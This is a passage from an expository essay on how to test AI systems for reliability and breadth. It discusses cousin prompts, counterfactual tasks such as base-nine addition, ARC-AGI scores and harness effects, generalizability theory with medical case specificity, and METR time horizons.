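The claim also depends on a measure that gives an agent an outcome consistency of 1 even if it fails every task every time. Reliability in the sense of repeated success depends on capability, because a system can't keep succeeding at something it can't do. A tester who wants to know whether a system will keep succeeding should report its success rate as well as its consistency, or use pass^k, which counts only success.

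The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each. Turning off random word choice may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

### Slightly different requests

Repeating a request exactly can't show what happens when another user asks for nearly the same thing. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with groups of similar requests, which they call *cousin prompts*, in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started with 541 requests from IFEval, a standard test, such as one for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. A language model then wrote nine cousins of each. Three reworded the request, three added a requirement that didn't conflict with the original, and three changed a detail, for example asking for around 450 words.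 Where a request had no detail to change, the last three set a different task with the same requirement.

The measure *reliable@k* is the share of groups in which a model succeeds on all *k* requests. It resembles pass^k, except that the model gets *k* different requests once each instead of the same request *k* times.

GPT-5 did best among the 46 models tested. It met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests, but succeeded on all ten requests in only 78.4% of the groups. The weakest model fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. The rankings also changed. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original requests and 7th on the groups.

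Rewording explains only part of GPT-5's loss. On the original and its three rewordings alone, it succeeded every time in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% with the changed details and 86.5% with the added requirements. Most of the cousins were new instances or slightly harder tasks, so a low reliable@10 mainly indicates weak reliability and only partly indicates weak stability under rewording. That stability also tends to go with skill at the task.

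The drop from 95.9% to 78.4% is also smaller than we would expect if the failures were independent. Ten independent requests, each with a 95.9% chance of success, would all succeed only about 66% of the time. GPT-5's failures were therefore concentrated in certain groups, which makes it more like Nadia than its overall score suggests. Some of those groups may contain faulty requests, since a language model both wrote the cousins and checked them. The check caught nearly all the errors that the researchers planted to test it, and GPT-5 succeeded on 78.4% of groups, so most requests were possible to satisfy. But the groups on which it failed could still contain faulty requests.

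The test also covers only part of what a user wants. A program checked requirements such as word count, but nobody assessed whether the blog post gave good advice about sleep.

### Easy and hard instances

A student who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too, so testers can often save time by setting only hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that the language models they studied could solve hard problems and still fail easy ones, so success on hard problems was not enough to show that a model would reliably solve easy ones.

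Those models are now several generations old. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, all 15 models were less accurate on the harder levels of GAIA, as we would expect of people. But these are averages, and they don't rule out failures on easy tasks. A model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones fails one easy task in ten. Some models were more consistent on the hardest level, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

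Small changes that hardly affect difficulty can also matter. In a preliminary test, Dong and colleagues varied only the word count specified in 48 writing requests. With Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures. A tester therefore shouldn't leave out easy instances or assume that success at 600 words guarantees success at 610. She can set a minimum number of instances at each level of difficulty and report the success rate for each level. If she also wants an overall rate, she can weight each level by how often it comes up in the work.

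## Testing success on new task types

A student who adds reliably may be unable to subtract, and testing her on more addition won't show this. To find out how far her arithmetic extends, a tester has to set kinds of problem she hasn't practised. These problems also have to depend on arithmetic, or her marks will mostly reflect something else, such as how well she reads.

### Choosing the types

The tester begins by listing task types that require the ability she wants to test. For two-digit arithmetic, she might include subtraction, word problems, missing-number problems such as 23 + ? = 57, finding the mistake in someone else's working, and adding hours and minutes on a timesheet. The types should differ in form and content. If they were all sums set out in columns, a student could pass every one with much the same routine.

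Testers can easily overlook a dimension on which tasks differ, such as scale. *Defining AI Agents* reports a claim by Felicia and colleagues that AI systems trained on spatial tasks at one scale fail on those at another. For example, a system trained to stitch wounds, which involves centimetres, would fail at planning a city, which involves kilometres. Tests of spatial reasoning should therefore include tasks at several scales.

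Next, the tester holds back some of the task types, preferably chosen at random. She should keep them secret from the teacher as well as the student, because a teacher who knows that the test will include timesheets will teach timesheets. When testing an AI system, she should also keep them secret from the company that trains it because, as Chollet pointed out, developers can prepare a system for a task that is still new to the system.

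She then checks that the held-back types are new. She can look through a student's old exercise books, but she usually can't see a language model's training data. She may therefore have to invent task types after the developers have finished training the model, or change a rule in a familiar task. Neither method guarantees that the training data contained nothing similar.

The held-back task types will also require skills and knowledge other than arithmetic, which the tester needs to check separately with *control tasks*. A word problem requires reading, so the tester can ask the student to explain what she has to find. A timesheet requires knowing that an hour has sixty minutes, so the tester can ask how many minutes are in an hour. If the student doesn't know, a low score on timesheets is poor evidence about her arithmetic, but if she knows and still fails, her arithmetic is a more likely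 cause.

Finally, the tester calculates a separate success rate for each type. She should also record whether the student saw worked examples or had answers marked during the test, since a type gradually stops being new as the student gets feedback on it.

### A thousand instances of one type

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 1,000 two-digit additions in base ten. It got all of them right, so by the rule of three its failure rate on such sums was probably no more than about 0.3%. On 1,000 two-digit additions in base nine, it got only 23.4% right.

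The first thousand sums measured success on one task type very precisely. Another million would have made that measurement more precise but given no information about base nine.

The formula for the standard error shows why, with task types now in place of sums and instances in place of repeats. If a tester draws *t* types at random from all those that require an ability, and sets *n* instances of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

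√( *B*/*t* + *S*/(*tn*) ).

*B* is the variance in success rates between task types, and *S* is the average variance between instances of the same type. Testing more instances reduces only the second term.

Suppose a student's success rates average 70% across all types of arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so *B* is 0.09 and *S* is 0.12. Testing 1,000 instances of a single type estimates that average with a standard error of 30 points. Testing 50 instances of each of 20 types takes the same amount of marking and reduces the standard error to about 7 points. With only one type, the tester also can't estimate *B*, so she won't know how large her margin of error is.

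The rule for perfect scores also applies to task types. If a student passes all ten randomly drawn types, she might still fail as many as 26% of the types the tester could have drawn.

These calculations assume that the tester draws the types at random, which is rarely possible because nobody has a complete list of the types of arithmetic problem. Testers instead choose types that come to mind or are easy to mark, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the calculated value.

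A large collection of tests can cover only a few types of task. *Defining AI Agents* describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which combines nine benchmarks (standard tests) from web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. Even if these contain thousands of tasks, the number of task types they sample is closer to nine, although some of the benchmarks may mix several types.

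### Three ways to summarise breadth

Employers and journalists usually want one number instead of a list of success rates. Here are invented results for two systems on five held-back task types.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 98% | 84% |
| Word problems | 97% | 83% |
| Missing numbers | 96% | 82% |
| Finding mistakes | 95% | 81% |
| Timesheets | 44% | 80% |
| **Mean over types** | 86% | 82% |
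| **Worst type** | 44% | 80% |
| **Share of types at 90% or above** | 80% | 0% |
| **Share of types at 80% or above** | 80% | 100% |

System C has a higher mean success rate than System D, but D's success rate on its worst task type is higher than C's on its own worst type. C has the larger share of task types above a 90% threshold, while D has the larger share above 80%.

The mean is the natural choice if the work will contain these types in equal amounts and all mistakes are equally serious. But four good results can hide a bad one, and the mean depends on how the tester divided the tasks into types. If she had counted adding times and subtracting times as two types, and each system had scored the same on both as it did on timesheets, C's mean would be 79% and D's would still be about 82%. D would then be ahead, even though neither system's answers had changed.

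Performance on the worst task type is a better guide when a user can't predict which type will come up next, or when failing at any of them would be disastrous. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes such a measure for AI agents. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores an agent in each family by its worst result there. To reach a given level, an agent must meet a threshold in every family, so excellent memory can't make up for poor reasoning.

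A system's worst result across task types is very sensitive to test errors and chance. A faulty answer key for one type can ruin it. Chance tends to lower it as the tester adds types. If a system's true success rate is 90% on each of 20 types, and the tester sets 50 instances of each, its worst observed rate will be about 81% on average. Comparing the worst results of a system tested on 20 types and one tested on five is therefore unfair to the first.

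The share of types above a threshold is useful to a manager who wants to know how many kinds of work she can hand over. But it doesn't distinguish a type that a system narrowly fails from one it can't do at all, and the choice of threshold can decide the ranking, as it does for C and D. A tester should therefore choose the summary and any threshold in advance, along with the division into types.

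### Grading breadth and level separately

The same problem arises on a larger scale when people ask whether an AI system has *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as the ability to do most tasks at least as well as a person. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade how well a system performs compared with people (depth) separately from the range of tasks it can do (breadth). An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

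Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counts as superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, the researchers judged that the leading language models were "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most tasks, and so classed the models as "emerging AGI".

These levels don't measure reliability, so a tester who needs to know how often a system will fail still needs success rates. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults will get nearly every two-digit sum right, because most adults do, but it could reach the same percentile on problems that most mathematicians can't solve while getting nearly all of them wrong.

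The scheme also doesn't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, or whether any are required. Morris and colleagues particularly emphasize learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They hesitate to set a figure for the share. In one place they say that a system passing the majority of a suitable set of tests can be assumed to have the corresponding level of generality, but in another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that passes 55% of the tests would qualify under the first description but not the second.

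They recommend that testers keep adding tasks, which is a good way to make sure that some types are new. They argue that once testers have looked hard enough, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. This is less reassuring when developers test their own systems, because they have less reason than rivals to search for tasks that those systems fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the scheme has no established procedure for changing the levels or the tests, and that these decisions remain linked to the laboratory that wrote it.

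*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to answer which tasks to include. It builds on the levels of AGI, but says that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people thoroughly enough. It proposes starting with a classification of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Such a list makes gaps easier to notice, although each ability will still need several task types.

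Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the division into narrow and general with five degrees of generality, because they think forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They also include a zero, below the five degrees, for something that can't do any task.

A first-degree system masters one task and can't transfer what it has learned even to closely related ones. One example is AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go. A second-degree system can also do related tasks, and a third-degree system covers several areas that require different abilities, such as language and logic. A fourth-degree system can work in the majority of areas of human cognition, and a fifth-degree system in all of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding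 a "broad" column between Morris and colleagues' narrow and general ones.

Five degrees of generality describe a system such as a board-game program better than two do. But the fourth degree still covers everything from just over half of the areas to nearly all of them, and counting areas requires deciding where each one ends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't specify how well a system must perform to "master" a task or to work "successfully" in an area. This matters because the threshold can change which system is broader, as with System C, which is broader than System D at 90% but narrower at 80%. Morris and colleagues are clearer because they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a *target* level of performance. The most informative description would combine the two schemes and give a degree of generality for each level of performance.

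### Changing a rule in a familiar task

Wu and colleagues tested whether language models had learned general methods or only the usual versions of common tasks. They created *counterfactual tasks* by changing a rule in each of 11 tasks, including addition, programming, chess and drawing, while keeping the general reasoning procedure the same. Someone who understands carrying should be able to add in base nine once told to carry at nine.

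The researchers also gave the models control tasks. For base nine, they asked for the number that follows a given one. This question is useful only if the change of base affects the answer. The number after 14 is 15 in both base nine and base ten, but the number after 18 is 20 in base nine and 19 in base ten.

These are some of GPT-4's results when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

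| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a program will do | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | A different rule for the number of symbols | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

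On the changed version of the chess task, GPT-4 scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, even though it always correctly identified where the knights and bishops started. The control results suggest that misunderstanding the new rules was not the main cause of these failures. Some of the changed rules are already in use, such as counting from 1, as the programming languages R and MATLAB do.

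However, the changed tasks may be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base nine have more digits on average. Some methods of adding in another base also involve extra steps. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks addition in base eight into converting the numbers to base ten, adding them and converting the total back. To add 14 and 57 this way, we convert them to 12 and 47, add these to get 59, and convert that to 73. A system that uses this method could add perfectly and still fail because it converted a number incorrectly.

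Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. When GPT-4 answered without step-by-step reasoning, it got 82.3% of sums right in base eight and 63.0% in base sixteen, but only 23.4% in base nine and 38.4% in base eleven. Bases nine and eleven are closer to base ten, but programmers use bases eight and sixteen far more often, so GPT-4 had probably seen more examples of them. In another task, the models worked out the positions of objects from compass directions. With step-by-step reasoning, Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual directions and 95% when the researchers swapped north and south. They suggest this may be because some graphing software inverts the vertical axis.

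Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to familiar conditions, not that they only recited. Most scores on the changed tasks were better than guessing, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed version too.

GPT-4 also improved when it saw worked examples. Its success rate in base nine rose from 38.6% to 48.1% after one example and 88.4% after sixteen. It may have already had a general method of adding and needed help applying it, or it may have learned a method for base nine during the test. Either way, base nine was no longer very new to it after sixteen examples. A tester should report scores both without and with examples, because the score without them measures what a system can do immediately, while the score with them partly measures how quickly it learns, as with Harlow's monkeys.

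Other researchers have changed the rules of analogy problems to examine whether language models can solve them. In a typical problem, *abc* becomes *abd*, and the solver must work out what *ijk* becomes. After Webb and colleagues reported that language models could solve many analogies, researchers in *Response* (2023) gave similar problems to people and to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, using an invented alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z. In this alphabet, if *xyl* becomes *xyk*, then *wbf* becomes *wbz*. The researchers tested people mainly to confirm that the new problems were fair. This is a sensible precaution for any invented task, because a task that nobody can do is poor evidence about a machine's ability.

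Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied with evidence that language models could handle the altered alphabets too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) then tested people and GPT models on alphabets with up to 20 letters moved, and on alphabets made of symbols. Using control tasks like those of Wu and colleagues, it found that the models could usually say which letter came before or after another. An inability to identify neighboring letters therefore doesn't explain their failures on the analogies, but the analogies also required the models to keep track of an unfamiliar order while they looked for the pattern. A tester could separate these demands by adding problems that use the invented order without any analogy, such as listing the next five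 letters.

All these models are now old, so their scores are no guide to what current systems can do. The method is still useful, but only with new rule changes. Base-nine addition has been a well-known test since 2023, so a high score on it today could come from training on base-nine problems.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar. Each puzzle in the original set, which he published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead uses games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and how to win.

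Success at the puzzles did not carry over to the games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original puzzles, which the foundation verified. In the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a preview version of the same model scored 0.37% on the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.5%, although people could solve every game. If the 98% had reflected a general ability to deal with new problems, Gemini should have done much better on the games.

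Scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On 3 September it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it information and carrying out its moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The higher score comes from a harness that lets a model use its developer's features, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing the information available to the model.

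The model was the same, so the 37-point gap is due to the test set-up. It is larger than the gap of about 33 points between Astra's lower score and Claude Opus 5's. The Next Web's headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model" is a fair description of the extra 37 points but not of the whole 99.9%, since a harness needs a model to choose the moves.

Which score matters depends on what we want to know. If we are comparing models, the harness should be the same for each. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's tools is buying the combination, so the higher score is more relevant to her, provided that her product includes the same tools. Similarly, we could test a student's arithmetic with or without scrap paper. Both results would be real, but it would be unfair to compare her score with paper to another student's score without it.

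The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is harder to explain. Newer models may be better at exploring unfamiliar situations. But the games were also no longer a new type by September, because developers had known about the format for at least five months and could have trained their models on similar games. The foundation scores models on games that it doesn't publish, which makes it harder to memorise solutions but doesn't prevent models from benefiting from practice on similar games. A high score on unpublished games therefore shows reliability at ARC-AGI-3 games, and is evidence of robustness only to the extent that such games are still new to the model.

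Running Claude Opus 4.6 and other older models with equally good tools would show how much of the progress comes from better harnesses. To separate wider ability from practice, the foundation could test Astra on a format that no developer has seen, as it did with Gemini in March. If Astra did well on its first attempt, practice on ARC-AGI-3 alone probably wouldn't explain its success. If its score fell to almost nothing again, the rise since March would look much more like skill at one kind of game. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true given its 99.9% score, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

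## Separating the two in a set of results

System A, from the earlier example, got 98% of additions and 20% of subtractions right, while System B got 75% of both. The four success rates average 67%. A's average is 8 points below that, and B's is 8 points above. The two systems averaged 86.5% on addition, 19.5 points above the overall average. If only these system and task differences mattered, A would get 67 − 8 + 19.5 = 78.5% of additions right. It actually scores 19.5 points higher than that on addition, and 19.5 points lower on subtraction than the same calculation predicts.

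Statisticians call this leftover difference an *interaction* between system and task type. Here the interaction is larger than the difference between the systems' averages, so neither system's average is a good guide to how it will do on a particular type of task.

### Four sources of variation

*Generalizability theory* extends this calculation to many systems and many task types. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that classical test theory treats a student's mark as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides the error by source. In a clinical exam, for example, the examiner, the actor playing the patient and the medical case can each add error to the mark.

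For systems tested on several task types, each score is the sum of five parts:

score = overall average + system + task type + interaction + residual.

The tester estimates how much each of the last four parts varies. *V*ₛ is the variance between systems' averages over all task types. *V*ₜ is the variance in difficulty between task types. *V*ₛₜ is the variance due to the interaction. *V*ᵣ is the residual variance, which comes from differences between instances of the same type and from chance on each attempt.

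Some of the apparent interaction in any table of results is due to chance. If *V*ᵣ is 0.12 and the tester sets five instances of each type, chance adds 0.12/5, or 0.024, to the apparent interaction. She can subtract this amount if she has set at least two instances of each type. With one instance per type, she can't tell whether a system failed because it can't do that type or because it happened to fail that instance.

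### How many types a ranking needs

Suppose the tester wants to know which systems are best across all task types that call on an ability, and gives every system the same test. With *n*ₜ types and *n*ᵢ instances of each, the coefficient for ranking the systems is

*V*ₛ / ( *V*ₛ + *V*ₛₜ/*n*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/(*n*ₜ*n*ᵢ) ).

It runs from 0, when the ranking is pure chance, to 1, when another test of the same design would produce the same ranking. *V*ₜ doesn't appear because a hard type lowers every system's score equally.

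Here are the results for 60 instances when *V*ₛ is 0.04, *V*ₛₜ is 0.06 and *V*ᵣ is 0.12.

| Task types | Instances of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.93 |

A million instances of one type would raise the coefficient only from 0.39 to 0.40. We should also expect a correlation of roughly 0.39 between systems' scores on one type and on another. If scores follow a bell curve, a test of one type will put two randomly chosen systems in the right order about 72% of the time. Twelve types with five instances each raise this to about 87%. Sixty types with one instance each would do better still, but the tester would have to write 60 kinds of problem and couldn't separate the interaction from the residual.

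### A dependable ranking is not a reliable system

The coefficient describes a ranking of a particular group of systems. If every system in the group gets 99% of every type right, *V*ₛ is zero and so is the coefficient, although all the systems are reliable and robust. If their success rates are 10%, 30% and 50% on every type, a long enough test will rank them almost perfectly even though none of them is reliable.

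The coefficient also depends on which systems are tested. Suppose the tester drops the weakest and strongest systems, so that *V*ₛ falls to 0.01 while the other variances stay the same. The coefficient for the test with twelve types then falls from 0.85 to 0.59, although no system has got better or worse.

A pass mark needs a different coefficient, since a system may fail only because the tester happened to choose hard types. Tavakol and Brennan explain that the error in a system's actual score includes the difficulty of the types as well as the interaction and the residual. The tester therefore adds *V*ₜ/*n*ₜ to the denominator. If *V*ₜ is 0.02, the coefficient for actual scores is 0.33 with one type and 0.82 with twelve.

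### Case specificity in medicine

Medical schools have found a large interaction. In 1978 Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka reported that a doctor's success varied greatly from one case to another, so success on one case predicted success on the next poorly. This became known as *case specificity*. Researchers had expected good doctors to share a general skill at solving clinical problems. In 1985 *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*, by Norman, Tugwell and colleagues, described very low correlations between scores on different problems as a consistent finding. The usual explanation was that each case requires its own medical knowledge, so a student who knows about hearts may still do badly on a kidney case.

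Norman and other colleagues later challenged this picture in *How specific is case specificity?* (2006). They analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with one or more questions about gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. The interaction between students and cases had an average variance of 0.0195, while the interaction between students and individual questions had a variance of 0.1106, over five times as much. About 80% of the error therefore came from differences between questions within the same case.

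The variance between students was even smaller than the variance from the interaction between students and cases, which was 0.0195. The correlation between scores on two questions was therefore below about 0.13 if the questions came from different cases, and below about 0.26 if they came from the same case. Success on one question was a poor guide to success on another, even when both were about the same patient. One reason may be that the students had all completed medical school, which leaves out most of the people who would have done much worse.

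These results don't show that clinical skill is general. The questions within a case differed in kind. A student may, for example, diagnose pneumonia correctly but choose the wrong drug. If we count diagnosis and treatment as separate task types, some of the variation within cases comes from differences between task types. As with arithmetic, the conclusion depends on where the tester draws the boundary between types.

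Some of the 0.1106 must also be chance. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the phenomenon is real or a product of imprecise measurement. They compare testing clinical skill with measuring someone's thumb, where repeated measurements hardly differ. A tester could measure how much of the variation is chance by asking the same question twice, but students would remember it. Repeating a question is easier with an AI system, because the tester can start each attempt with no record of the last one.

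A later Korean study, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, reports that cases accounted for between 0% and about 2% of the variance in marks, and treats this as support for the view that cases matter little. But variance between cases measures only how much the cases differ in average difficulty. Case specificity is an interaction between student and case, so it could be large even if all the cases were equally hard on average.

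The Canadian results also qualify the advice to use as many types as possible. For a fixed examination time, the ranking coefficient was lowest (0.54) with one question per case and highest (0.58) with two or three. The formula favours more cases when the number of questions is fixed, but each new case takes time to read. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to a related kind of exam, adds that many cases with a single question each are too demanding for test-takers.

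### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Researchers have recently begun to apply generalizability theory to AI agents. Vasundra Srinivasan's *Deployment Decision Reliability* (2026) uses it to study how large a test of agents on long tasks needs to be. Pan and colleagues cite this analysis as a way to tell whether one agent's apparent advantage is really an interaction between agent and task. An employer who mistakes such an interaction for a general advantage may buy an agent that did well only because the test happened to suit it.

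In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B completed 74.7% of short tasks and Qwen3 30B completed 75.8%, but on very long tasks Llama completed 54.5%, 20 percentage points more than Qwen. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks, at 94.9%, but fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%. The short-task ranking would therefore have misled anyone choosing a model for long tasks.

The fullest analysis is *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which examines what sort of ranking a set of results can support. It uses nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models, run in 13 harnesses, on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a single benchmark, the coefficient for ranking combinations of model and harness was between 0.94 and 0.99. The coefficient for ranking models, whatever harness they run in, was between 0.15 and 0.84.

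Adding similar tasks would hardly help rank the models, because most of the remaining error came from the choice of harness. Even an unlimited number of them would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that this would raise the coefficient for ranking models across kinds of task from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using only 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 and cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of tests.

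These estimates are uncertain because only nine models attempted every benchmark and each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. On four benchmarks the researchers had left out, their model scores agreed with the rankings better than simple averages did, but three of these comparisons covered only six or seven models. The researchers also warn that a dependable ranking doesn't guarantee dependable scores. On every benchmark, the scores were considerably less dependable than the rankings.

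Some evidence suggests that the interaction between models and tasks is small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes models' scores across many benchmarks and finds that one large component, which it treats as general capability, accounts for most of the pattern. A much smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise, seems to distinguish models that are good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

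This is compatible with what Hardy and colleagues found. A collection that includes both weak and strong models will have a large *V*ₛ, but the interaction can still determine which of two similar models is better at a given job. A large general component also doesn't show that skill at one task type carries over to another. If the developers with the most money train their models on every type, those models will do well on every type even if no skill carries over.

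### Capability and generality

Generalizability theory needs a group of systems to compare. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) wanted to measure a single system's generality separately from its capability. In their example, two agents attempt six tasks of four items each, and both average 62.5%. The first gets at least one item right on every task, while the second gets none right on two of the tasks. The first looks more general because its scores vary much less from task to task.

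When we arrange the items by difficulty, however, we see that the second agent does consistently well on easy items and fails only on harder ones. The first agent is equally uneven at every level because it always fails items from one of the four subject areas. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore consider the second agent more general. For them, an agent is fully general if it can do *everything* up to some level of difficulty.

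They draw a curve of each agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), at each difficulty *h*. The agent's *capability* is the area under the curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

Its *generality* is 1 divided by the *spread* of its success across difficulty levels. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5, no spread and infinite generality. An agent that solves half of the items at every level up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but it is much less general. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which uses an earlier version of the measure, notes that an agent perfect up to difficulty 5 and one perfect only up to difficulty 2 are equally general, though the first is more capable.

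In practice, the two measures can rank agents differently. On one set of letter-series problems, a person was more general than a computer program but less capable, which an average score would not show. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that any score based only on the average gives the same mark to agents with different profiles, so it can't predict how they will do on a harder or easier mix of problems.

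A lack of robustness and a lack of reliability both lower generality in this sense, so generality is not the same as robustness. The first agent's curve is low because it always fails one subject area, but an agent that failed the same share of items at random across all areas would have the same curve.

The result also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. If she rates subtraction as harder than addition, System A's curve drops steeply from 98% to 20%, and A is fairly general up to the difficulty of addition. If she rates them as equally hard, A fails at some tasks of that difficulty, and its generality is much lower. She could base difficulty on features of the problem, such as the number of digits, or on how many other systems solve it, and these measures may give different ratings.

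### Whether stability belongs to the model or the task

A similar division helps with stability under rewording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave nine models 100 examples from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, random additions to the text and other settings. A model counted as stable on an example only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Across combinations of model and dataset, the success rate accounted for 92.4% of the variance in stability.

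The models were more stable than we would expect from their success rates alone. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, they were right 95% to 97% of the time and stable on 81% to 94% of reviews. If their mistakes had fallen at random, they would have been stable on only 33% to 54%. Their mistakes were concentrated on the same reviews, as Nadia's are on the same sums.

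The six datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science questions, and hard datasets lower every model's success rate and stability together. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for much of the 92.4% figure, so it doesn't show that models hardly differ in stability. To find out whether they do, we have to compare models on the same dataset, where difficulty is the same for each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, two OpenAI models differed by one point in success rate, but the larger was stable on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The study also left out closed models, such as those behind the main commercial chatbots.

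The kind of rewording may matter too. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that their changes acted like interchangeable sources of noise. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) changed spelling, grammar, style and meaning in six tasks and found that the effects depended heavily on the task. When models picked out names in a text, names from unfamiliar regions affected them most. When they worked out whom a pronoun referred to, the pattern was almost entirely different. A tester who tries only typing errors may therefore miss the changes that matter for her task. Some of the changes in *FLUKE*, such as adding "not", can alter the right answer, so they test more than stability under rewording.

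### Two readings of a time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's results by the length of the tasks it can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* and *80% time horizon* are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those success rates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. METR has since reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

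The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap can come from unreliability within one kind of task or from differences between kinds. Suppose two systems both have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. System E has an even chance on every four-hour task and an 80% chance on every 40-minute one. Half of the four-hour tasks are in programming and half are in data analysis, and System F always completes the programming tasks and always fails the data analysis tasks. It also always completes the same four-fifths of the 40-minute tasks. A manager can rely on F for four-hour programming tasks but can't rely on E for any four-hour task.

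*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as the shopkeeper's chance of a correct bill does when her errors are independent. This may seem to favour the reading on which results are erratic, but the 50% and 80% horizons suggest that the chance of failure per step differs from task to task. If time is proportional to the number of steps, a geometric fall makes the 50% horizon ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. A four-hour horizon at 50% would then go with one of about 77 minutes at 80%, which is much longer than the 80% horizon of forty minutes.

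But a system can show a geometric decline even if its results are consistent. Suppose it always fails at one kind of step and always succeeds at the others. If that kind makes up 1% of steps and is scattered at random among the tasks, the system will complete a share of 0.99ⁿ of *n*-step tasks, as if it had a 1% chance of failing at each step, but its result on any given task will be the same every time.

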